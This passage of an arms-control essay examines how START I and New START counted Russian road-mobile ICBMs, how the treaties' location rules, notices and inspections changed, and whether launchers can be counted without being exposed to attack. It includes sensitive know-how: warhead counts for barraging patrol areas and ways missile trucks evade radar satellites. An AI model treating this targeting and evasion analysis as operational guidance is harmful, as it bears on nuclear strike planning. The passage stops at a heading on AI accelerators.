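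The accounting was weakest for missiles that had left the factory before the monitors arrived. In 1990, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had transferred SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. According to the U.S. State Department, the transfer preceded the signing of the INF Treaty and so did not violate it. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-23s, but American monitors did not arrive there until July 1988, too late to see the missiles leave.

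The same could have happened with SS-25s, which the plant was already shipping to military units by then. For the SS-24, the monitors had only five months at Pavlograd, so the United States had to rely on Soviet declarations and its own intelligence to count almost the whole production run. If the Soviet Union had hidden a few missiles before declaring its starting figures, the starting count would have left them out, and the totals would still have added up every year.

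## What New START dropped and what it kept

START I expired on 5 December 2009, and for the next fourteen months American inspectors had no right to visit Russian missile bases. New START came into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. It dropped START I's separate limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs, so a mobile launcher now counted the same as a silo. It also dropped most of the rules on where mobile launchers could be.

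| Subject | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Home of deployed trucks | Restricted area of at most 5 square km, with at most 10 launchers | Basing area, with no limit on size or number of launchers |
| Range of ordinary trips | One deployment area of at most 125,000 square km | No limit |
| Exercise dispersals | At most two in two calendar years, with notices | No limit and no notices |
| Operational dispersals | Notice within 18 hours, and a right to suspend monitoring | No such category |
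| Relocations | Notice 24 hours before and 48 hours after, and a limit on how many at once | Notice within five days after, as a change in data |
| Displays in the open | Seven requests a year | None |
| Factory exits | Up to 30 foreign monitors at the gate | Notice 48 hours before a missile leaves, and no monitors |
| Spares for mobile launchers | At most 250 missiles and 110 launchers | No cap on missiles; launchers count toward the 800 |
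| Unique identifiers | Missiles for mobile launchers | All ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |
| Inspections of deployed forces | 15 counts and 10 warhead inspections a year, with recall of trucks for a count | 10 combined inspections a year, with no recall |

One of New START's deletions helped monitoring. Under START I, a government could stop inspections in both countries by declaring an operational dispersal, and New START removed that option. Under New START, a government could temporarily exempt a single facility in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster, but had to explain why.

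Article VIII of New START replaced dispersal notices with a vague duty. A government that thought its own actions were likely to look ambiguous had to take steps to reassure the other side, for instance by announcing in advance that it was raising the readiness of its forces. Because each government made this judgment for itself, Russia could have dispersed all its launchers without notice, and the United States could only have raised the matter afterward in the treaty's commission.

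### Basing areas

The US government's commentary on the treaty, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, explains that each side had to base its deployed launchers at ICBM bases, but that the treaty did not restrict where they could go. A launcher still belonged to its base while on patrol a thousand kilometers away. US officials compared these patrols to those of missile submarines and bombers. They accepted the patrols because launchers in the field can survive an attack, which they considered stabilizing.

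Under New START, a basing area was the part of a mobile-missile base where launchers were based and their shelters stood. It was similar to START I's restricted area but lacked the limits that made a restricted area useful for counting. Russia could have put 40 launchers of two types in a basing area of 50 square kilometers. New START also set no outer boundary for the base, although the site diagrams the two governments exchanged marked the boundaries for inspections.

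Suppose an American satellite photographed a loaded SS-25 launcher on a forest road in 2012, 800 kilometers from the nearest base. Under START I, only a relocation notice or an operational dispersal would have explained its location. New START required no such explanation, at least for deployed launchers, so American analysts could no longer use the location to judge whether the launcher was a declared one or an extra.

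Under New START, spare missiles and empty mobile launchers, unlike loaded ones, still had to be at declared facilities or in transit between them for no more than 30 days. A spare missile in an undeclared warehouse was therefore still a violation. A loaded launcher could legally spend a night there, but after several months the United States could have argued that Russia was basing it there. The case of the SS-25s awaiting their shelters suggests how long such an argument could have lasted.

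### Following a missile instead of a truck

With the location rules gone, the count depended mainly on records of individual missiles. New START extended START I's unique identifiers to every ICBM, submarine missile and heavy bomber. START I had required notices of data changes to include the identifier only for mobile ICBMs, according to the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*.

The owner put each missile's number on its first stage and launch canister and, if the missile was deployed, on or near its launcher too. Trucks still had no numbers of their own, but a loaded truck now carried its missile's number where inspectors could read it.

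A new mobile missile could have passed through the records as follows:

- **8 June:** Russia gives notice that one missile will leave the Votkinsk factory in 48 hours. The notice states the missile's type and identifier and the factory's coordinates, so the Americans can try to photograph the departure.
- **14 June:** The missile reaches the maintenance facility of a base. Russia has until 19 June to report the change in its data, and the missile now appears in the records as a spare.
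- **1 July:** A crew loads it onto a launcher, and both become deployed. Russia has until 6 July to report this.
- **August:** The launcher spends three weeks in a forest in another region. Russia reports nothing.

If the crew later took the missile off for repairs, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed, and Russia again had five days to report the change. START I had counted the empty launcher as if it still contained a missile. New START could drop this rule because empty launchers still counted toward its limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Declaring launchers empty could bring Russia's deployed total below 700, but would not have let it exceed 800 overall.

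The five-day rule did not apply to changes in the number of warheads. START I had attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. The two governments updated these figures every six months and had another 30 days to send them, so a warhead figure could be about seven months old. Analysts could no longer calculate Russia's warhead total by multiplying its launchers by a number in the treaty, and needed inspections to check what individual missiles carried.

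New START also made it easier for the owner to document destroyed missiles and launchers. START I inspectors had watched workers destroy each mobile missile, but under New START they could look at the remains afterward. Twice a year, the owner had to keep about a quarter each of the year's eliminated missiles and mobile launchers on display at a declared site for 30 days. Two visits therefore let inspectors see about half of what the owner reported destroying. They could also come at other times and check whatever was on display.

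### Inspecting a base when launchers are away

New START combined START I's count of launchers and its warhead inspection into a single visit, the Type One inspection. Each side could make ten of these a year across all missile, submarine and bomber bases, and could visit at most two bases twice. Each side could also make eight Type Two inspections a year, which covered spares, destroyed weapons and former bases.

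Consider a Russian base with 36 deployed launchers and 36 shelters. Twenty launchers are at home and 16 are in the field.

An American team lands at 06:00 on 3 June, and at 10:00 its leader names the base it will inspect. A Russian escort then has to say how many of the base's deployed missiles are present.

Of the 36 launchers, 20 are present, or 56 percent. If fewer than half had been present, the team leader could have gone ahead, picked another base served by the same airport, or flown home without using up one of the ten inspections. The 50 percent rule replaced START I's recall, so the 16 absent crews can stay where they are, and the escort does not have to disclose their location. The rules for bombers were stricter, since escorts had to give the location or region of each absent bomber.

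By 11:00 on 3 June, Russia must have stopped movement out of the base, as under START I, and crews may no longer begin adding or removing warheads.

The team must reach the base by 10:00 on 4 June. In a briefing of up to an hour, the escorts state in writing how many missiles and launchers of each type are present and how many warheads are on each deployed missile. They also provide a diagram marking where everything is.

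At 11:00 on 4 June, the team leader chooses one of the 20 launchers for a warhead count and one of the 16 shelters that the escorts have declared empty. The freeze ends for all the others.

The escorts take the inspectors to the chosen launcher, where they read the missile's identifier. Russia may drive the launcher to a special site and prepare the front of the missile out of sight, but the inspectors can watch the drive and check beforehand that the site contains no other warheads. The count follows START I's rules on covers, viewing time and distance.

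If the escorts say that an object on the missile is not nuclear, they must convince the inspectors, and may use a neutron detector to do so. The detector must be between seven centimeters and two meters from the object. The inspectors compare its readings with measurements of the natural background, taken at least 50 meters from any missile.

At the chosen shelter, the crew opens the doors so the inspectors can look inside. If the shelter holds a launcher with a missile, the inspectors may also count its warheads. Finally, they go through the maintenance facility, read the identifier on every spare missile and check for anything undeclared. This part can take up to 24 hours, or 32 if both sides agree.

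An extra launcher would have had a good chance of escaping this inspection. If Russia had kept a 37th in one of the 16 shelters it declared empty, the inspectors would have had a 1 in 16 chance, about 6 percent, of opening the right shelter. In the START I version of the same base, with four restricted areas, they would have had a 25 percent chance of choosing the right area. The odds under New START improved when more launchers were at the base. With 34 present, only two shelters would have been declared empty, and the chance would have been 50 percent.

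A 37th launcher in the forest was even harder to find, because New START dropped the recall deadline after which satellites could search for it. The count of 16 absent launchers was only the difference between two figures Russia supplied, and those launchers could be anywhere in the country, among launchers from other bases.

Absent launchers also weakened the warhead count. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes a calculation by Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists. If Russia put too many warheads on 10 percent of its missiles and inspectors chose ten missiles at random, they would have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one overloaded missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent). If 20 percent were overloaded, the chance would be about 90 percent.

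The calculation works for silos because they cannot move. With mobile launchers, inspectors could choose only from those at the base, and up to half could be away without giving the team leader the right to switch to another base. Russia could have kept the overloaded missiles in the field whenever an American team might arrive. It would have had to do this for years, despite short-notice inspections and the launchers' need for maintenance. Even so, inspectors could not have assumed that the launchers they saw were a random sample.

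### Why the rules changed

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that both governments hoped to simplify START I's monitoring, cut the cost of its notices and inspections, and interfere less with military operations. Their delegations included former START inspectors who knew which procedures had not been worth the trouble. Relations had also improved since 1991, and each side may have had more confidence that the other intended to comply.

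New START also covered fewer sites than START I, with 35 in Russia compared with 70 across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the new treaty allowed almost twice as many inspections per site each year as START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the figures behind the comparison as 28 inspections a year under START I and 18 under New START.

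If each inspection counts once, the rate rose from 0.40 inspections per site under START I to 0.51 under New START, an increase of 29 percent. Mullen's figure is right only if each Type One inspection counts as two because it combined two START I inspections. That gives 28 inspections for 35 sites, or 0.80 per site. Counting them double is reasonable for silos but too generous for mobile launchers, because a Type One inspection did not require the recall of trucks or a full count of the launchers in a chosen area.

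Russia had its own reason to want the old rules gone, since in practice they bound only Russian crews. The United States had no mobile missiles, so it could not offer matching restrictions. After 2001, American monitors also remained at the Votkinsk missile factory, while Russia had no monitors at an American one. Russian officials objected to this imbalance.

The negotiators also had little time, according to Sokov (2026). *End of New START* describes the treaty as a temporary remedy that the two sides negotiated in haste, between the summer of 2009 and the spring of 2010, because START I was about to expire. They left the harder subjects for a later treaty, which they never concluded. Haste helps explain why New START attempted so few new things, but it doesn't explain well why the treaty dropped the location rules, since the negotiators could have copied them from START I.

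The change also went against the view of Scowcroft's staff, who thought in 1989 that deeper cuts needed a more exact count. Twenty hidden missiles are 1.25 percent of START I's limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers but 2.9 percent of New START's 700. American officials answered that twenty missiles were still too few to matter. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Senate that he and the military leadership did not expect Russia to be able to cheat on a militarily significant scale, because of the treaty's verification rules and the ability of American forces to survive an attack and adapt. The United States could also load reserve warheads onto its own missiles if it caught Russia cheating.

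This standard was looser than an exact count but defensible, partly because the United States had survivable forces and a reserve of warheads. A country without these would have had more reason to insist on the old rules.

### The ratification dispute

In the months before the Senate voted, critics of the treaty focused on three gaps in how it treated mobile missiles: spare missiles, trains and the Votkinsk factory.

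Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, set out the first two in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (2010), within weeks of the signing. He pointed out that the treaty limited launchers and deployed missiles but not spare missiles or the warheads on them. He imagined a Russian missile truck followed by a vehicle carrying reloads. The truck would count but the reloads would not, and the crew could load another missile within hours of firing the first. An American silo was a much worse place to reload because Russia knew where it was.

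The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* confirms Ford's point that the treaty did not limit how many spare missiles Russia could build, although it did monitor them. But the convoy he described would have violated the treaty, because spare missiles had to stay at declared facilities or travel between them, and a forest where a launcher was on patrol was not a declared facility. The two governments had also agreed in a statement attached to the treaty that neither should produce, test or deploy systems designed for rapid reload.

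That statement was weaker than START I's rules because it did not define rapid reload, although both sides understood the term roughly as START I had defined it. New START also dropped the required 100-kilometer gap between bases and missile depots and the limit of two spare missiles at a base's maintenance facility. Russia could legally have stored dozens of missiles at such a facility and sent its launchers back for them in a war. The main counterargument was that rapid reload was unlikely. Both delegations said so during the negotiations, and a base that had just launched its missiles would have been an obvious target.

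The limit of 800 gave more protection against a quick buildup before a war. If Russia had 700 deployed missiles and bombers, it could have at most 100 other launchers to load. Even if all 100 were missile trucks carrying three warheads each, they would add 300 warheads, or 19 percent of the permitted 1,550. In practice fewer than 100 were available, because the 800 also had to cover test launchers and bombers under repair.

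Ford's second argument relied on the treaty's definition of a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the self-propelled device on which it is mounted. A locomotive pulls a railcar, so the railcar is not self-propelled. Ford concluded that launchers on trains might fall outside the limits, even with missiles on them. He was unsure of this and invited the administration to correct him.

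The Obama administration replied that the treaty used a broader term, "ICBM launcher", which meant any device intended or used to contain, prepare for launch and launch an ICBM. The treaty left out trains only because neither side had missile trains at the time. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* supports this reading. It defines a deployed launcher as an ICBM launcher that contains an ICBM, apart from those for tests, training and space launches. The definition does not depend on whether the launcher moves under its own power. An empty railcar launcher would also have counted toward the 800.

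The administration had the stronger argument about the limits, but Ford's point had more force for inspections. The rules on basing areas and shelters used the narrower term "mobile launchers", so if Russia had built missile trains again, the two governments would probably have had to agree on new procedures for inspecting the trains' garrisons.

The loss of monitoring at Votkinsk was the most serious of the three for counting mobile missiles, because START I had relied on monitors at the factory gate to detect missiles that never reached a declared base. Supporters of New START replied that the Bush administration had already left the monitoring out of its November 2008 proposal to Russia. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, said that the monitors had been there because of fears about large stocks of spare missiles and launchers, and "that has proven not to be a genuine worry." Supporters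 also pointed to the 48-hour notices.

The first reply shows that the decision had support in both parties, but not that it was safe. The notices were useful, but they covered only the missiles that Russia announced, whereas monitors at the factory gate could find an undeclared one. To catch an unannounced missile without monitors, the United States needed a satellite overhead when it left the factory and analysts who could recognize its railcar among the other traffic.

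If they did recognize a missile leaving a factory, the notices made it easy to judge, since leaving without a notice was a violation. START I had allowed the same inference across most of Russia, but New START allowed it only at a few factory exits. They might well have missed one missile, but they would have been much less likely to miss a steady flow of them for years, and only a large hidden force would have been militarily significant under Gates's standard. Brooks's argument was therefore stronger than it first appears, as long as Russia did not time its shipments to avoid the satellites.

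The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. In its first eleven months in force, the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notices, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States. Both sides met the limits by the 5 February 2018 deadline, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) records.

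### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. On 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty.

Sokov explains that Russia considered itself still bound by the numerical limits but no longer obliged to accept inspections or exchange data. Russia argued that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits suspension unless a treaty forbids it. The United States replied that New START had no provision for suspension and rejected Russia's suspension as unlawful.

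The suspension removed nearly everything that had replaced the location rules for mobile launchers. The Americans no longer learned when a missile would leave Votkinsk, which identifier it had or which base received it. They still had their satellites, but no current Russian figures to compare with the photographs. Since 2009, Russia had not had to explain a loaded launcher that appeared in one.

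In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. President Donald Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode from that week, mention a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement. If there was such a deal, it did not lead to negotiations in that time. On 5 August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments had no dialogue on the subject. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should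 have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Their agreement is a statement of intent and does not give any side the right to count another's launchers.

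## Whether launchers can be counted without being exposed to attack

START I depended on a claim that Scowcroft's staff had doubted in 1989: that a government can reveal how many mobile launchers it has without revealing where they will be when an enemy might strike. The argument for the claim has four premises:

- Inspectors and satellites count launchers at known bases, and only at intervals.
- Notices about launchers in the field arrive late or give only rough locations.
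- The patrol area is too large for an attacker to destroy.
- A government that feels threatened can disperse its launchers and stop reporting on them.

The patrol area was too large to destroy, but its size protected a launcher only if it had already left its base and nobody could find it.

### Launchers at home

A launcher is an easy target in its garrison, the cluster of shelters inside a restricted area. Hobson (1991), in *The ICBM Basing Question*, imagined a force of 500 SS-25s in 56 garrisons, each less than 800 meters across. Fourteen missiles from a single American submarine could have destroyed every garrison, with two warheads for each. Ten years later the Natural Resources Defense Council, in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001), planned a similar attack on Russia's actual force, assigning 100 warheads to the 40 garrisons and ten main bases of the SS-25s.

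The Natural Resources Defense Council took the locations from START I data, but satellites had already found the garrisons. That is the usual answer to the objection that the treaty gave attackers a target list, and it is a good one. In the year the treaty was signed, Hobson described the garrisons in an academic journal, including the 100 meters between shelters. Four of the ten SS-25 bases had housed SS-20s, and the Soviet Union had handed over diagrams of their garrisons under the INF Treaty. The START coordinates were also not very precise. According to the council, a satellite photograph showed the train parking sites at Bershet' several hundred meters from their declared positions, so the photograph would have been more useful to an attacker.

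The counts made launchers slightly more vulnerable to attack, since an inspection brought a base's launchers back to base and a display kept launchers beside their shelters. But neither affected more than a small part of the force at once. If the United States had used such a moment to destroy 36 of Russia's 360 SS-25s, 324 would have been left. To bring them all back, it would have had to inspect all ten bases at once, which Russia would almost certainly have recognized as unusual.

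Knowing the number of missiles can also help an attacker, even without their locations. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) explains that China protected its missiles at fixed sites partly by not disclosing how many it had. If American planners had located 20 missiles but couldn't rule out a twenty-first, they couldn't be confident of escaping retaliation. A declared and inspected total of 20 would remove that doubt.

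This matters much less for a force of 360, because an attacker who has located 300 launchers can be fairly sure that others remain. A large force is therefore easier to count without exposing it to attack than a small one, so a country with few missiles has a reason to refuse a count that Russia could accept.

### Bombarding the patrol area

The area one warhead can cover depends on its explosive power and on how much blast the target can withstand. In Hobson's calculations, a half-megaton warhead exploding at the best height destroys a missile train within about 5 kilometers. He thought the SS-25 truck was probably weaker than a train, which gave a radius of 7.1 kilometers, but he allowed that it might be as strong. The Natural Resources Defense Council calculated a radius of 2.875 kilometers for a 100-kiloton warhead, using a US military handbook in which the damage meant an overturned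 truck and a crushed missile.

With a radius of 5 kilometers, each warhead covers π × 5² = 78.5 square kilometers, so an attacker needs about 1,600 to match the area of the largest deployment area START I allowed. Overlapping the circles to close the gaps between them would raise the number to about 1,900, but the table does not include this overlap.

| Warhead | Lethal radius | Warheads for 125,000 square km | Warheads for ten such areas |
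|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 2.875 km | 4,800 | 48,000 |
| 500 kilotons, stronger truck | 5 km | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 500 kilotons, weaker truck | 7.1 km | 790 | 7,900 |

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads, too few to cover ten areas even with the largest radius. New START's limit of 1,550 would not quite have covered two. If 36 launchers were hiding in one area, an attacker whose warheads each had a 5-kilometer radius would have needed 44 warheads per launcher. Trains were safer still once they had scattered. Hobson estimated that 1,500 warheads aimed along the 160,000 kilometers of main Soviet railroad would have destroyed only 6 percent of the missiles traveling on it.

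The Americans had planned to protect the Midgetman with a stronger launcher instead of a larger deployment area. The launcher would have survived a half-megaton explosion more than 1.6 kilometers away, and by Hobson's figures an attacker would have needed 1,100 warheads to cover 10,000 square kilometers. *The Case for Mobile ICBMs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a similar estimate by Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and his staff. They estimated that destroying 90 percent of 500 Midgetmen spread over slightly more than that area would take 112 Soviet SS-18s, or 1,120 warheads at ten per missile. SS-25s would have needed 190,000 square kilometers for the same protection, which helps explain why START I's deployment areas had to be so large.

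An attacker could use somewhat fewer warheads by bombarding only the roads. Li uses China's average of 0.17 kilometers of road per square kilometer of land, which gives about 21,000 kilometers of road in a deployment area of the maximum size. Covering those roads would take about 3,700 explosions of 100-kiloton warheads, compared with 4,800 for the whole area.

Larger warheads are a bigger worry, because START I limited the number of warheads but not their explosive power. Under Hobson's scaling, one 20-megaton warhead covers as much area as about eleven half-megaton warheads. He suggested that a future treaty could limit explosive power too.

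### How old a position has to be

An attacker who knows where a launcher was a short time ago needs to bombard only the circle the launcher could have reached since then, not the whole deployment area. The next table assumes that the launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour in an unknown direction, and a lethal radius of 5 kilometers.

| Time since the truck left a known place | Farthest it can be | Area to cover | Warheads |
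|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 square km | 16 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,030 square km | 64 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,100 square km | 256 |
| 5 hours | 200 km | 126,000 square km | 1,600 |

The number of warheads an attacker needs rises with the square of the time the truck has had to move. After five hours, the circle it could have reached is as large as the largest deployment area, so knowing where it started no longer helps. Closing the gaps between explosions would take more warheads, for example seven instead of four after 15 minutes.

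An attacker needs far fewer warheads per truck when launchers leave together, because one bombardment can hit many of them. The garrisons at Teykovo stood 15 to 25 kilometers apart. An hour after all 36 trucks had left, about 110 warheads, or three per truck, could have covered nearly everywhere the trucks might be.

Li did a similar calculation for Chinese DF-31 missiles, assuming that an American submarine's missile takes 14 minutes to arrive. He found that an attacker would need 8 to 16 warheads of 100 kilotons each for a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour, depending on how many roads it could take, and 2 to 4 at half that speed. He concluded that several hundred warheads would have a strong chance of destroying 20 such missiles if the United States knew where they were. The Natural Resources Defense Council suggests that one warhead would be enough for an SS-25 moving at 20 kilometers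 an hour if the warhead exploded within about 15 minutes, but at that speed the truck would leave the council's own lethal radius in less than nine minutes.

START I's notices did little to expose relocating launchers to attack, because the owner reported a launcher's positions only after its journey had ended. A delay alone would not have been enough, since a crew might stay in one place for a week, and a two-day-old position would then be as useful to an attacker as a fresh one. By the time the owner sent the list, the launcher had already left every position on it except the last, which was a declared facility. The main exception was a stranded truck, but the owner could avoid sending its coordinates.

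Old positions can still reveal habits. The Natural Resources Defense Council points out that past exercises might show which routes, refueling points and backup bases crews prefer, and commanders in a crisis would probably be reluctant to try unfamiliar ones. START I's relocation reports revealed little of this because they covered the roads between bases, not a truck's practice trips around its own deployment area, where it would hide.

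### Leaving in time

Submarine missiles can arrive within 10 to 15 minutes of launch. Hobson estimated that after detecting an attack, a force of 500 SS-25s needed about 50 minutes, including the time to issue the order and start the trucks, to spread out enough that destroying the force would take more than 1,500 warheads. Missile trains needed about four hours. A government that waited until it detected incoming missiles would therefore have acted too late. The right to disperse in a crisis helped only if the government used it earlier, when it judged that an attack was likely.

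Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, describe China's choice in a crisis between dispersing its mobile missiles early and waiting. At the time, China reportedly kept the missiles in garrisons and stored the warheads elsewhere. Dispersing the missiles early might escalate the crisis by signaling that China expected a nuclear attack. If China waited, the United States might first strike the garrisons, or the roads and tunnels the warheads had to pass through.

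Suspending notices would not have solved this problem, because satellites could still have watched the launchers leave. The ordinary right to keep launchers in the field was more useful protection, since it let Russia have part of its force outside the garrisons every day without alarming anyone. Glaser and Fetter call these daily deployments standard Russian practice.

### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

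This assumes that nobody can find a launcher once it is in the field. The best-known test came in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles from trucks and the US-led coalition tried to destroy the launchers from the air. According to Glaser and Fetter, American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties in six weeks against some 30 launchers without a confirmed kill. Iraq fired 88 missiles in that time.

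Pilots often had a very good idea of where to look. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which PBS quotes, counted 42 occasions when strike crews saw a Scud being launched. The crews could see the target well enough to drop a weapon in only eight of these cases. Coalition aircrews reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers, but the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats the survey's finding that most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or other objects that looked like Scuds.

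The hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers shows how well crews can hide from aircraft that control the sky, but it is weaker evidence about a nuclear attack. American forces often knew roughly where a launcher was, and that would have been accurate enough for a nuclear warhead. A Scud launcher was also small enough to hide under a highway overpass. Glaser and Fetter note that China's DF-31A missile alone weighs ten times as much as a Scud, and that its truck travels with a conspicuous group of support vehicles. The United States also had not studied Iraq's launch sites and hiding places before the war, but it has probably spent years studying China's.

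### Following trucks from space

In the 2000s the United States planned a system called Space Radar to follow moving vehicles at night and through clouds, which ordinary cameras can't do. Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, assumed that it would have 21 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers. This kind of radar picks out a truck because movement toward or away from the satellite changes the frequency of the echo. Li found several ways for a crew to break the track:

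- **Obstacles:** On a street of three-story buildings, a satellite would have less than a one in four chance of seeing the truck. On a road lined with trees, it would have almost none.
- **Direction:** A truck driving at right angles to the radar's line of sight disappears for 36 to 100 seconds. If this happens at a busy intersection, the radar may not know which vehicle to follow afterward.
- **Shape:** A box with flat, tilted sides reflects most of the radar signal away from the satellite. Reducing the truck's apparent size to the radar from 10 square meters to 2 would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. Reducing it to 0.2 would raise the number to 200.

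Li concluded that Space Radar could not follow Chinese missiles continuously if China took such simple precautions. His argument depends partly on the cost of satellites, which by 2016 had fallen sharply for cameras but not for radar. Glaser and Fetter estimated that radar coverage of China's mobile missiles would cost $100 billion or more. But companies were building small camera satellites for as little as $100,000 each, and Glaser and Fetter thought the United States might soon be able to afford nearly continuous pictures of the whole Earth, at least in daylight and clear weather. They also cited research showing that the United States had some success during the Cold War in locating Soviet mobile missiles from their radio signals.

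They still expected China to win the contest if it sent its missiles out early, could launch them from places it had not prepared, and hid them well, for example by using decoys and tunnels and sending radio messages in short bursts.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press take nearly the opposite view in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). They argue that hiding is becoming harder because better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors now work together with computers that process the results quickly. They also warn that cutting arsenals could be dangerous, since an attacker would have fewer targets.

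The two pairs disagree less than it seems. Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding mobile missiles remains a major challenge, and Glaser and Fetter acknowledge that sensors are improving. They disagree about whether the hiders can keep up. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other, which is a reason to distrust any forecast that assumes only one of them will improve. The warning about smaller arsenals applies to attacks on launchers that the attacker has found. If the attacker has to bombard blindly, cutting its own warheads makes the attack harder.

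### The strikes of 2025 and the newest satellites

In 2025 Israel attacked Iran's missile forces after years of preparation that included smuggling attack drones into the country. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Is the Hunt Back On?*, considers this closer than the Scud hunt to how a determined government would go after an enemy's strategic weapons. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in later waves.

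The smaller waves suggest that the campaign worked, though the number of launchers is a wartime claim, and similar claims in 1991 proved badly wrong. Even if the number is right, two thirds of the launchers survived, which would be a catastrophic failure against a country whose launchers carry nuclear warheads.

CSIS also modeled an American nuclear attack on China's mobile ICBMs in the 2030s. Very few launchers survived if China stayed at its peacetime alert level. If its forces were on high alert, at most 22 launchers survived, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS took its estimates of the chances of detection from *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020), which had found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in earlier decades too. The results depend on these estimates, which nobody outside the governments concerned can check. In the model, the launchers also go to underground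 sites that the United States might already know about, whereas an SS-25 can fire from unprepared ground if the terrain allows. CSIS considers such an attack very difficult, partly because the United States would have to hold back warheads to deter Russia.

Commercial radar satellites have multiplied. SatNews (2026) reports that several companies' constellations can pass over the same point at sea more than once a day, which helps authorities find ships that have switched off their tracking signals. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* (2026) argues that combining radar and camera satellites could make it possible to track missile launchers over wide areas.

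A few passes a day are far from enough to track a moving truck. With four evenly spaced passes a day, a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could go 240 kilometers between them, farther than in the last row of the table above. To destroy the truck with only 16 warheads, the attacker would have to detonate them within 30 minutes of taking the photograph. The missile's flight takes about 14 minutes, leaving about 16 minutes to transmit the picture, recognize the launcher, decide to attack and aim the missile. Frequent passes are more dangerous to a crew that stays in one place, unless it is well hidden.

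Software that searches pictures automatically could save many of those minutes, but it will make mistakes. Suppose a deployment area contains 36 launchers and 10,000 other large trucks, and the software recognizes 95 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the other trucks for launchers. It would mark about 34 launchers and 100 other trucks.

An attacker with enough warheads could tolerate the false alarms and fire at all 134 detections, missing only two launchers, though it would have to worry about both. Someone checking a treaty limit would count 134 launchers when there were only 36, and would need to examine every truck before accusing anyone. They could accept a few misses if the aim is to detect militarily significant cheating, but not a hundred false alarms. Satellites could therefore leave launchers dangerously exposed and still be no substitute for a declared count.

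### Whether notices are still worth giving

Notices are still useful when surveillance improves. A satellite can find an SS-25 launcher on a road, but the image doesn't show whether it is one of the 360 declared launchers or an undeclared one. To tell without declarations, analysts would have to see the whole force at nearly the same time or track every launcher continuously. A government that could do this would not need notices, but it could also destroy the launchers. Their owner would then have little reason to keep mobile missiles or to sign a treaty designed to preserve them.

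Some notices become more dangerous to give as satellite coverage improves. A START I relocation notice gave the place and day of a launcher's departure. The sharpest American satellites have a narrow field of view, so they are useful mainly when their operators know where to look, which they could learn from the notice. In the 1990s the operators would probably have lost the launcher soon after it left, but a denser network of satellites might follow it all the way. The damage would be limited, because only 54 of Russia's 360 road-mobile launchers could relocate at once.

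The positions reported afterward could also help train software to recognize launchers, a use the negotiators had little reason to consider. Each one gave a place and time at which an SS-25 was on the road, so analysts could find stored pictures from that moment and label the truck in them. It is hard to know how much this would add, since displays in the open already gave satellites a clear view of the same trucks, but pictures taken on the road would be better training data for finding trucks there.

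New START's notices exposed launchers to less risk of attack, because they never showed where a launcher was in the field. An attacker gains little by learning the serial number of a missile at a base it has already photographed. But leaving out field locations meant that analysts could no longer treat a loaded launcher far from its base as a sign of cheating. As satellites improve, owners of mobile missiles will probably still insist on leaving them out, and a future treaty would have to rely more on factory records and on counts at the bases.

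## Whether AI accelerators can be confined to declared sites

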